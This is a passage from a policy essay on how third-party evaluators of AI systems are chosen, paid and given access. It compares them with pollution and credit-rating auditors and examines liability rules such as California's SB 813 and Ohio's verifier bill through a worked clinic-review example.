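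Duflo and colleagues also tentatively estimate that the reform cost only about $1,300 per factory, against a benefit of $7,300. The reform ran for only two years, and the engineers might start colluding with the auditors if it became permanent. Pollution is also easier to re-check than most of what AI evaluators study, because a second engineer can take another sample from the same pipe.

### Who pays for a credit rating?

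Credit rating agencies have the same conflict of interest. They judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, and the borrower usually pays them. Until 1974, Standard & Poor's charged investors for its ratings of company bonds, while its rival Moody's already charged the companies. The economists Jiang, Stanford and Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Standard & Poor's had given lower ratings than Moody's, but after it began charging companies too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. They rose only for bonds that promised higher fees or came from companies with weaker finances, where the agency had more reason to please the company.

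Higher ratings are not necessarily wrong, since Standard & Poor's might have been too harsh before. A study by Griffin and Tang, which Duflo and colleagues cite, examined accuracy more directly by comparing two teams within one agency that assessed complex bundles of debt. The internal surveillance team was more accurate than the team closer to the business, and the difference between their assessments predicted which ratings the agency later had to cut. Since both teams worked there, a general lack of skill at the agency cannot explain the difference.

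Reforms in the United States have mostly let companies keep choosing their own auditors. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, Congress created a body that decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and fines them. Three former heads of the financial regulator supported forcing companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues wrote that in every audit market they knew of, the audited company hired the auditor directly.

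### Does the fear of a lawsuit make auditors more honest?

Fear of liability probably makes auditors somewhat more honest. In 1995 the US Congress made it harder for investors to sue auditors. Marshall Geiger and Kannan Raghunandan studied companies that went bankrupt before and after the change. They found that after it, auditors were less likely to have warned that the company might not survive.

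This is a comparison over time, so something else about the late 1990s may have contributed. It also covers only companies that failed. An auditor who is afraid of being sued may also warn about healthy companies, which hurts those companies and leads investors to ignore warnings. An AI evaluator with the same fear could call every model dangerous or avoid drawing conclusions. Injured people can sometimes sue evaluators, as described earlier, but the threat of liability works best if somebody can tell whether a report is careful or only cautious.

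### How do AI developers choose and pay their evaluators?

The developer normally decides who evaluates it. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic named METR, Accenture (a consulting firm) and SecureBio, a non-profit that tests whether AI models could help someone create a biological threat. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November 2026, including METR and Apollo Research. Both companies had joined a White House accord whose signatories promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but the accord still lets each company pick its own.

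Outside testers of AI systems are paid in much more varied ways than the auditors in Gujarat were. METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, although developers give it access and free use of their models. SecureBio asks some companies to cover its costs and takes nothing from others. It discloses the funding in every public report and refuses any payment that depends on the results.

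Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work. Accenture is large enough to survive losing Anthropic's business, but it earns money by helping companies and governments adopt AI, so it has a commercial reason to want customers to trust AI models. Anthropic acknowledged there was no settled way to fund independent evaluation.

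Refusing a fee removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but an evaluator may still depend on the developer for access. METR can test a released model without the developer's cooperation, as it did with two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in early 2025, but it needs that cooperation to test an unreleased model or read internal documents. A developer that dislikes a report can invite a different evaluator next time, much as a factory in Gujarat could hire a more lenient auditor.

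### How much do evaluators get to see?

Until recently, evaluators often had very little access. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 before its release on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. It used the kind of connection software developers use and had a small amount of extra information from the company. The model did so well that the tests could not establish an upper limit on its abilities, and METR said it would need more hard tasks to find one. Relying partly on evidence Anthropic had supplied, METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks.

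Access then improved a good deal. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees desks, company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic describes this as employee-like access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised the same in September, but Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI's November agreements fall short of that promise. Mowshowitz still thinks OpenAI chose credible partners and valuable investigations.

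More access does not make evaluators independent. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers "No". METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR on those grounds. He also thinks METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has.

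The last objection is the most serious. METR could keep an employee off an assignment that involves a friend, and it could hire more people, but it cannot stop Anthropic from ending the arrangement. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators with the government supervisors who work inside some banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisors.

Access does not ensure useful results either, as Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) points out. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that evaluators need both expertise and tests that others can repeat.

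### Who decides what the public can read?

Some earlier contracts required METR to submit its reports to the developer for approval. For a pilot project in early 2026, METR negotiated agreements that gave developers no right to approve its report on the industry as a whole. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) calls this a meaningful improvement but adds that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

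*Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions under the October arrangement, but it can remove sensitive information. The lack of a veto matters less if the company removes most of the important evidence, as Anthropic did with METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic said these cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a legitimate aim, but outsiders cannot check whether every cut served it.

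METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether its own findings depended on that material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are. But much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and neither METR's researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to combine it. Readers who cannot see that evidence have to trust METR's judgment as well as its honesty.

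Two of METR's reviews suggest that it deserves some trust. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. In October 2026 METR also published an unfavourable review of how OpenAI monitors its AI agents, which led OpenAI to make changes.

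The auditors in Gujarat who wanted to keep their clients rarely reported anything so unwelcome. But a few critical reports cannot show how often evaluators soften others. Brundage and colleagues observe that the public seldom learns whether a developer or evaluator has toned down or withheld negative findings. In Gujarat, only the engineers' second visit revealed how many reports were false. Nobody appears to have re-checked a random sample of AI evaluations in the same way.

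Somebody should check evaluators' reports for the kind of clustering that Duflo and colleagues found, because repeated findings that models fall just below a danger threshold could be a warning sign. Such a pattern would not prove dishonesty, because developers might hold a model back or add safeguards until it only just passed. There are still too few reports for the pattern to mean much.

### What do developers do with the findings?

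Developers can use outside findings to fix problems before release, but they usually decide for themselves whether a finding requires action. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says its members use outside assessments "where appropriate" to confirm their own results, add independent methods and fill gaps in expertise. When METR disagreed with Anthropic about the early warning threshold, it could publish its opinion but could not make Anthropic adopt it.

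Developers also write the documents that most customers are likely to read. A system card, published with a new model, describes the developer's tests and safeguards. Developers sometimes publish alarming results about their own models in these cards. In the card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI concludes that the model meets the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capabilities, and lists the protections it added in response. But a developer can also quote an outside test in a card without explaining the test's limits, so SecureBio publishes its own report or statement alongside the developer's when public disclosure is appropriate.

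OpenAI has also said that a good outside report should state which claim the evaluators set out to test and give evidence that the result is valid, including how they checked for problems that could distort it. This would help readers notice when a developer relies on a narrow test to support a broad claim, but not when an evaluator leaves something out to keep the developer happy.

### Would the proposed rules make evaluators independent?

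Brundage and colleagues, who work in the field, propose several ways to protect auditors from pressure from the companies that pay them. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, and people would have to wait before moving between an auditor and a developer in either direction. Standard contract terms would stop developers from shopping around for a lenient auditor. Developers could correct factual errors in a report but not influence its conclusions. An "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American body that supervises financial auditors, could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

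The other proposal, AEF-1, is a voluntary standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations. SecureBio, which helped to write it, says that under the standard it asks for models close to the version the public will use, and for versions without safety filters, to see what the model could do if somebody got around them. SecureBio says it chooses its own methods, writes its own conclusions, and states in its report if its access was inadequate. Developers can ask it to remove confidential business information but not unfavourable results, and it discloses whether any removal affected its conclusions.

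| | Gujarat experiment | Brundage and colleagues | SecureBio, applying AEF-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | Researchers, at random | Standard terms to prevent shopping for a lenient auditor | No rule |
| Who pays? | A common pool, at a flat rate | Disclosure now, with other ways of paying to be explored urgently | Some developers cover costs, never depending on results |
| Who re-checks the work? | Independent engineers, for a random 20% of readings | An "auditor of auditors" and public studies of audit quality, paid for partly by AI companies | No rule |
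| What does poor work cost? | Lower pay in the second year | Possible loss of accreditation | No set penalty |

The AEF-1 rules, as SecureBio applies them, deal mainly with what happens after a developer chooses an evaluator. They would prevent some abuses, such as a developer deleting a bad result, but an evaluator that followed all of them could still worry about being invited back. SecureBio also keeps some test questions secret and compares the model's scores on those with its scores on the others. This can reveal whether the developer trained the model on the test, but not whether SecureBio reports honestly.

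The plan from Brundage and colleagues is closer to the Gujarat design because somebody else would examine the auditors, but it still resembles the existing system for financial auditors, whom companies choose and pay. Brundage and colleagues recognise the problem with payment. A proposal in Tech Policy Press would go further by having the leading AI companies pay for assessments through a common fund that the Frontier Model Forum would help set up. Evaluators would then depend less on any one developer, but if the Forum's members also decided who received the money, evaluators would have a reason to avoid offending the whole industry.

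Random assignment would be harder for AI than for pollution. Few organisations can evaluate the most advanced models, and each needs time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year where learning about a client is expensive. An accreditation body could exclude evaluators with a serious conflict of interest or inadequate security, then randomly assign each developer one of the rest for three years. The developer could object for those reasons, but not because it expected an unfavourable report.

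Re-checks would be easier to introduce. A second evaluator could repeat a random fifth of the tests on the same version of the model, without the first evaluator knowing which ones. This would work well for scores on programming tasks, but less well for a conclusion such as "the risk is low", because two honest evaluators could read the same evidence differently. For conclusions like that, the second evaluator would have to check whether the first had considered the important evidence and explained its reasoning.

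Someone with power over the developer would also have to read the results. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to the company's board, its executives and in some cases regulators, and a shortened version to the public. In Gujarat, the auditors sent their readings to a regulator that could cut off a factory's electricity.

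## Which liability rules would produce real oversight?

A company has the best reason to buy real oversight if it must pay for the harm that bad oversight lets through and the mere appearance of oversight would not help it in court. Five rules are the main candidates. The hiring company could always be liable for its overseers' failures. The overseer could share liability and be required to hold capital or insurance. The companies could decide by contract who is liable. A certificate from an approved verifier could protect a company that is sued. Or people harmed by an AI system could recover their losses without proving that anyone was careless.

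One case can test all five. A chain of clinics uses an AI system to decide whether to renew prescriptions, and pays a vendor to have a person check each decision. Each of the vendor's reviewers approves about 300 decisions a day, at 96 seconds each, and changes about one a week. One reviewer approves the renewal of a drug that is dangerous to take with the patient's new heart medicine. The patient suffers a serious bleed, and her losses come to $3 million. The vendor has $1 million and no insurance that covers the claim.

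Suppose the AI gets one decision in 300 wrong. Each reviewer then sees about five mistakes a week and corrects at most one. The vendor knows how fast its reviewers work, the clinics know how rarely they overturn a decision, and the developer knows from its other customers how often the system is wrong, but nobody has combined these figures.

### Should the hiring company always pay?

Under this rule, the clinics owe the patient $3 million if a reviewer was careless, even if the reviewer works for an independent contractor. The clinics chose the vendor, agreed the price and can change the pace, so they can fix the problem most easily. They gain nothing by hiring a vendor with no money or by staying out of its work. They also have a good reason to ask the developer for its error rate and to plant errors in the queue.

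The rule is less attractive when a small practice hires a multinational review company, because a $3 million judgment might bankrupt the practice. An indemnity from the review company would help, but if the practice failed to negotiate one, the patient might not collect the full judgment. The patient should therefore be able to sue the review company as well.

She would still have to prove that the reviewer was careless and that a careful reviewer would have caught the mistake. The clinics could also avoid liability for reviewers by not using any, unless the law requires review or a court decides that using the AI without review was careless.

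### Should overseers have to carry insurance?

If the vendor shares liability and must carry a $3 million policy, the patient can collect even if the clinics go bankrupt. Having to buy insurance also removes much of the price advantage of a vendor with no assets to lose in a lawsuit.

Some of the businesses that AI auditors would examine support making those auditors liable. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) quotes a letter in which the state's Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups call for auditors to face legal consequences for negligence. Although the groups were opposing a bill to register auditors, and their members would benefit from sharing liability, they are right that an auditor with nothing at stake is a poor safeguard.

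Insurers are withdrawing from AI risks, and they cannot easily tell whether a reviewer is paying attention. If an insurer charges every vendor the same premium, compulsory insurance compensates the patient but gives the vendor no reason to slow down.

Insurers could fix the pricing problem by basing premiums on how many planted errors a vendor's reviewers catch. Suppose an insurer charges $60,000 a year to a vendor whose reviewers catch most of the planted errors and $150,000 to one whose reviewers miss most of them. The second vendor could then save $90,000 a year by improving, whether or not anyone is ever injured. The insurer could also make the vendor pay the first $200,000 of each claim, an amount this vendor could afford but that would be large enough to matter to it.

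Legislators would have to make sure that the insurance is available before they require it. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly on insurers' pending requests to exclude AI from coverage. They also want governments to require the most advanced AI companies to carry explicit cover for AI risks if they sell to the state. A government could set the same condition for review vendors.

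A company might also set up its own overseer without enough money to pay damages. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* lists deliberately undercapitalising an AI-related subsidiary to avoid damages as one ground for holding the companies behind it liable. This would help if the clinics owned the vendor, but the vendor in the test case is an independent company that has little money.

### Could the companies settle it by contract?

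The clinics and the vendor understand their work better than any legislator does. They can agree on a caseload, base the fee on review time instead of the number of approvals, and tie part of it to how many planted errors the reviewers catch. If these terms work badly, they can change them within a month, much faster than a legislature can amend a statute.

But the patient has no say in the contract. The clinics may be happy with 300 approvals a day, because the review is cheap, the prescriptions go out on time and they can say on their website that a person checks every one. The vendor is happy because it is paid. If neither expects to pay for injuries, their bargaining will leave the review as it is.

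Supporters of contractual freedom can reply that this objection concerns who is liable to the patient, and that contracts work well once the law has settled that. They are right, which is why contract cannot replace the other rules. The clinics will want a better contract if they must pay the $3 million, but if only the vendor must pay, they can keep the present one and leave the patient $2 million short.

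### Should a certificate protect a company in court?

When a company lets outsiders examine its AI system, they may find something that an injured person can use against it. Legal protection for passing the examination would reward the company for taking that risk. The best-known attempt to offer such protection is California's SB 813, a bill by Democratic state senator Jerry McNerney. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2026, after legislators had removed nearly all of the protection.

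Under the March 2025 version of California's SB 813, the state's Attorney General would have designated private organisations to certify AI models and applications. If a certified system injured somebody, the certificate would have been a defence to any claim except one for intentional misconduct. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) gives the example of a company that notices serious safety problems in certified self-driving software but puts the cars on the road anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not have held the company or the developer liable.

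The committee's analysis also warned that companies would be better off not examining the certified systems they used, because then nobody could show that the companies had caused harm on purpose. Certifiers competing for customers would be tempted to lower their standards. The bill's sponsor, a non-profit called Fathom, hoped to become a certifier.

A group of academics and civil society experts supported the bill because independent specialists could update safety standards faster than a government agency. The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent plaintiffs, answered that a company could already cite compliance with a good standard as evidence of care. If the standard was bad, they saw no reason for injured people to lose their claims. The attorneys seem to have the better argument, since they accept everything useful about expert standards and object only to the immunity.

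McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a presumption that the developer of a certified system had taken due care, which a claimant could overcome with evidence. The bill still contained a presumption of reasonable care in May 2025, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). The presumption was gone by the summer of 2026, and that July McNerney accepted a much weaker clause, under which an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from an AI system.

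That clause is in the final law, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and a state agency must set the criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", or verifiers, by 1 January 2028. No company has to hire a verifier, and failing to follow one of the standards does not by itself make a company liable. A verifier may charge the company it assesses market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.

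The Business Software Alliance (2026), an industry group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, opposed even this version. It argued that companies would feel obliged to buy supposedly voluntary audits to defend themselves in court. It also complained that the bill neither explained which standards would count nor required verifiers to have any minimum experience. The complaint about experience is serious, because a jury may give a lot of weight to a state-approved verifier. But the clause itself probably changes little, because a company could already try to use a good audit as evidence of care.

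Other states have gone in different directions:

- Connecticut's legislature passed a bill in May 2026 for a pilot with up to five verifiers. Companies whose systems pass would get "evidentiary support" in private lawsuits, according to Fathom, which backed the bill. A university institute will evaluate the pilot.
- Virginia ordered a study of whether to license verifiers.
- Illinois made audits compulsory. The largest developers must hire an outside auditor every year to check that they comply with the state's AI safety law, give the auditor the material it needs and publish a summary.

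According to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the Illinois and Virginia measures are law, and so is a second California bill, under which only people on a state register can audit AI systems. In Congress, a bipartisan draft from June 2026 would require large developers to hire a licensed verifier twice a year.

Supporters consider the verifier model a sensible division of labour. Gillian Hadfield, who studies AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, describes a system in which the government sets the safety outcomes, licensed experts check them, and companies choose whether to take part. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people.

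### What would Ohio's bill do for the patient?

Ohio's House Bill 628, introduced in December 2025, shows how this could happen. It had committee hearings in March 2026 (Ohio House of Representatives, *House Bill 628*). According to Maisva's *H.B. 628 Bill Analysis* (2026), a court would presume that the defendant is not liable if a licensed verifier had verified the AI system for the kind of risk that caused the injury. To overcome the presumption, the patient would need clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the usual one in civil cases. Ordinary carelessness would not be enough; she would have to show that the defendant did one of several things, such as acting recklessly, misleading the verifier or hiding a known weakness from it, and that this caused her injury.

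The bill would give the clinics a reason not to test their reviewers. Suppose a verifier had approved the clinics' system for medication errors. If the clinics had tested their reviewers, found that they missed four in five mistakes, and hidden this from the verifier, they could lose their protection. If they had never tested the reviewers, they would probably keep it, unless the patient could persuade a court that approving 300 decisions a day was reckless.

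A good verifier could prevent this by requiring, as a condition of its approval, that clinics regularly test their reviewers with planted errors and report the results. Breaking such a condition can also defeat the presumption, so clinics would have to comply to stay protected. But the bill lets each verifier propose its own requirements, subject to the Attorney General's approval, and clinics would prefer a verifier that never asked about the reviewers.

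California's law can do less harm here. The clinics could show the jury their audit, and the patient could present evidence of the reviewers' workload. The ordinary rules would then determine who pays.

### Would strict liability make the reviewer's fault irrelevant?

The EU's new product liability rules already make developers of defective software liable without proof of carelessness. A broader strict liability rule could make the clinics or the developer pay whenever a wrong decision by the AI injures a patient.

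The patient would benefit most, because she would not need to find out who clicked "approve", how long the review took or whether a better reviewer would have noticed the mistake. Her claim could fail on these questions under any rule that depends on a reviewer's carelessness.

Strict liability would also take away much of the legal value of nominal oversight. In a negligence case, the clinics can tell the jury that a person checked every renewal. Under strict liability, they pay for the harm anyway, so a reviewer is worth hiring only if the reviewer prevents some of it. The clinics might decide that software that checks for dangerous drug combinations would do more good than the reviewers, and they could well be right. They might never find out under a rule that requires a human signature on every renewal.

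In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main basis of liability for developers of foundation models, the very general models behind chatbots and AI agents. Most legal scholars writing on AI liability prefer a different basis, but much of their work is about narrower systems such as self-driving cars. Foundation models do many things in many settings, and Ramakrishnan thinks a flexible standard of reasonable care suits them better. Negligence can also give more weight to benefits that go to people other than the developer.

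An invented example shows why those benefits matter. Suppose the renewal system saves the clinics $2 million a year, gives patients benefits worth $5 million that the clinics cannot charge for, and causes $3 million of injuries even with every reasonable precaution. Its benefits exceed its harms by $4 million. Strict liability would make the clinics pay $3 million to save $2 million, so they would switch the system off. They would keep it under a negligence rule, and the injured patients would bear the loss.

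This is a good objection to strict liability for a model that millions of people use in ways its developer barely profits from. It is weaker for a prescription service, because the clinics can charge for much of what the service is worth to patients. Injured patients could also fairly object to bearing losses for everyone else's convenience. The law would address much of Ramakrishnan's concern if it held the company that uses AI to make a specific kind of decision strictly liable, and held the developer of the underlying general model liable only for negligence.

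Ramakrishnan's defence is qualified, and two of the proposed reforms would bring negligence closer to strict liability. Under the first, courts would allow more claims for financial and emotional harm when a model behaves much as a human wrongdoer would. The second, a "malfunction doctrine", would let a claimant take the case to a jury without further evidence of the developer's carelessness if a model did something closely analogous to a crime or an intentional wrong, or clearly fell short of the safety people are entitled to expect. A prescription renewal that any pharmacist would have refused might qualify. The patient could then take the developer to trial without first reconstructing how the developer had trained the model, although the jury might still decide that the developer had been careful.

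Ramakrishnan is more pessimistic about liability as a whole. The prospect of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks, and no change to the liability rules can fully solve this. Since society depends on developers to discover these risks, Ramakrishnan wants regulators or neutral outside experts to make sure developers investigate them.

The same worry applies to the clinics' reviewers, because the next patient who sues can use a test that shows how many mistakes they miss as evidence. Strict liability reduces this problem, since the clinics must pay whether or not they knew, but the results could still help other patients realise that the system had harmed them.

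If only the developer is strictly liable, the clinics can keep their 300 approvals a day while the developer pays for any resulting harm. The developer could raise its price for customers with poor review or refuse to supply them, but it would first have to identify them.

| Rule | Who pays the patient? | Who can see the problem? | Who gains by fixing it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring company always pays | The clinics, if a reviewer was careless | The clinics, if they test the reviewers | The clinics |
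| Overseer shares liability and insures | The clinics, if liable, and the vendor's insurer | The vendor, and the insurer if it tests | The vendor, if its premium depends on the tests |
| Contract alone | Whoever is liable anyway, perhaps only a vendor with $1 million | The clinics, if the contract lets them test | Whoever bears the cost under the contract |
| Certificate, as in Ohio's bill | Perhaps nobody | The verifier, if it examines the reviewers | The clinics, if they would otherwise lose the certificate |
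| Strict liability | The clinics or the developer | The developer sees the AI's mistakes, the clinics see the reviewers | Whichever of them is liable |

### What if companies stop supervising?

Under the ordinary contractor rule, a company that closely supervises its vendor can be liable for the vendor's mistakes, so some companies may prefer to know less about the vendor's work. Sharing liability with the vendor does not remove this incentive if companies are liable only when they control the work. Holding them liable in every case removes it, as does strict liability.

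If legislators keep the control test, they could at least say that a clinic does not exercise control by planting errors or re-reading a sample of decisions. Clinics could then test the vendor's reviewers without helping a patient argue that the clinic ran the vendor's business.

A duty to keep records would make it harder for the clinics to use ignorance as a defence. The law could require them to keep a record of every decision, including who reviewed it, how long the review took, what information was on the screen and any changes made. If the clinics could not produce the record, the court could presume that the review was careless. The clinics should keep these records themselves, because the vendor's copies might be lost if it closed. Ohio's bill would require verifiers to keep the documents behind their annual reports for ten years, but those documents may not cover individual renewals.

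Records show that reviewers approved nearly everything, but to show that they missed errors, the clinics also need results from tests with planted errors. Making these tests compulsory would answer part of Ramakrishnan's worry, because a company could not protect itself by choosing not to test.

A company might still run an easy test. Limiting the use of a bad result in court when the company promptly acted on it could discourage this. American evidence rules already generally stop a claimant from using repairs made after an accident to prove negligence, so that companies are not afraid to make them. A clinic that learned its reviewers missed four mistakes in five would deserve some similar protection if it cut their caseload within a month, but not if it did nothing.

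### What if good evaluators leave the market?

Fear of lawsuits could drive out careful evaluators while careless ones stay. Suppose a well-run non-profit has $5 million in reserve, a shell company has $50,000, and each can lose only what it has. If the shell company has a 1% chance each year of a $10 million judgment against it, its expected loss is $500 a year. Even if the non-profit's greater care cuts its chance to 0.1%, its expected loss is $5,000 a year, ten times as much. The non-profit also has to consider the staff it would dismiss if it lost everything.

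Verifiers could fear losing a licence as much as losing a lawsuit. Under Ohio's bill, the Attorney General must revoke a verifier's licence if a system it verified causes a material harm of the kind it was licensed to prevent, although the verifier may get a chance to put things right. A verifier that approves 50 systems, each with a 2% yearly chance of causing such a harm, has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.98^50) of facing revocation within a year. Careful verifiers might reasonably refuse to verify anything important. Revoking licences for careless work would make more sense, and California's approach is closer to this. The grounds its agency must consider include conflicts of interest, poor documentation and false statements in audit reports.

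Evaluators have a better claim to legal protection than review vendors. An evaluator that publishes its findings helps many people who never pay for them, so it captures only a small part of the benefit of its work. Ramakrishnan's argument about benefits to others therefore applies quite well to such evaluators. The vendor in the test case works privately for one client and could charge that client for the extra time that slower reviews take. A safe harbour like the one Brundage and colleagues propose for evaluators who follow good practice should not extend to a firm that approves 300 renewals a day.

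Compulsory insurance would remove the shell company's advantage, but small non-profits might struggle to afford the premiums. A common fund that AI developers pay into in proportion to their size could cover premiums as well as fees. According to the California Assembly committee's analysis, Anthropic has suggested government or pooled funding so that evaluators do not depend on any one developer.

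At present, the company under examination often pays some of the costs. METR investigated the hacking of the AI company Hugging Face, which the Transparency Coalition describes as an attack by OpenAI. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI paid for the credits METR used, and that the investigation cost $400,000 in tokens, the units in which developers charge for using their models. Few non-profits could easily find that much money for one investigation, and an evaluator that needs it from the company it is investigating is in an awkward position, though this doesn't show that OpenAI influenced the findings.

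Pooled payment alone would not make evaluators careful, because an evaluator with a guaranteed fee and protection from lawsuits could do a poor job without penalty. Somebody would have to repeat a random sample of its tests, as the engineers did in Gujarat, and stop giving it work if the results did not match.
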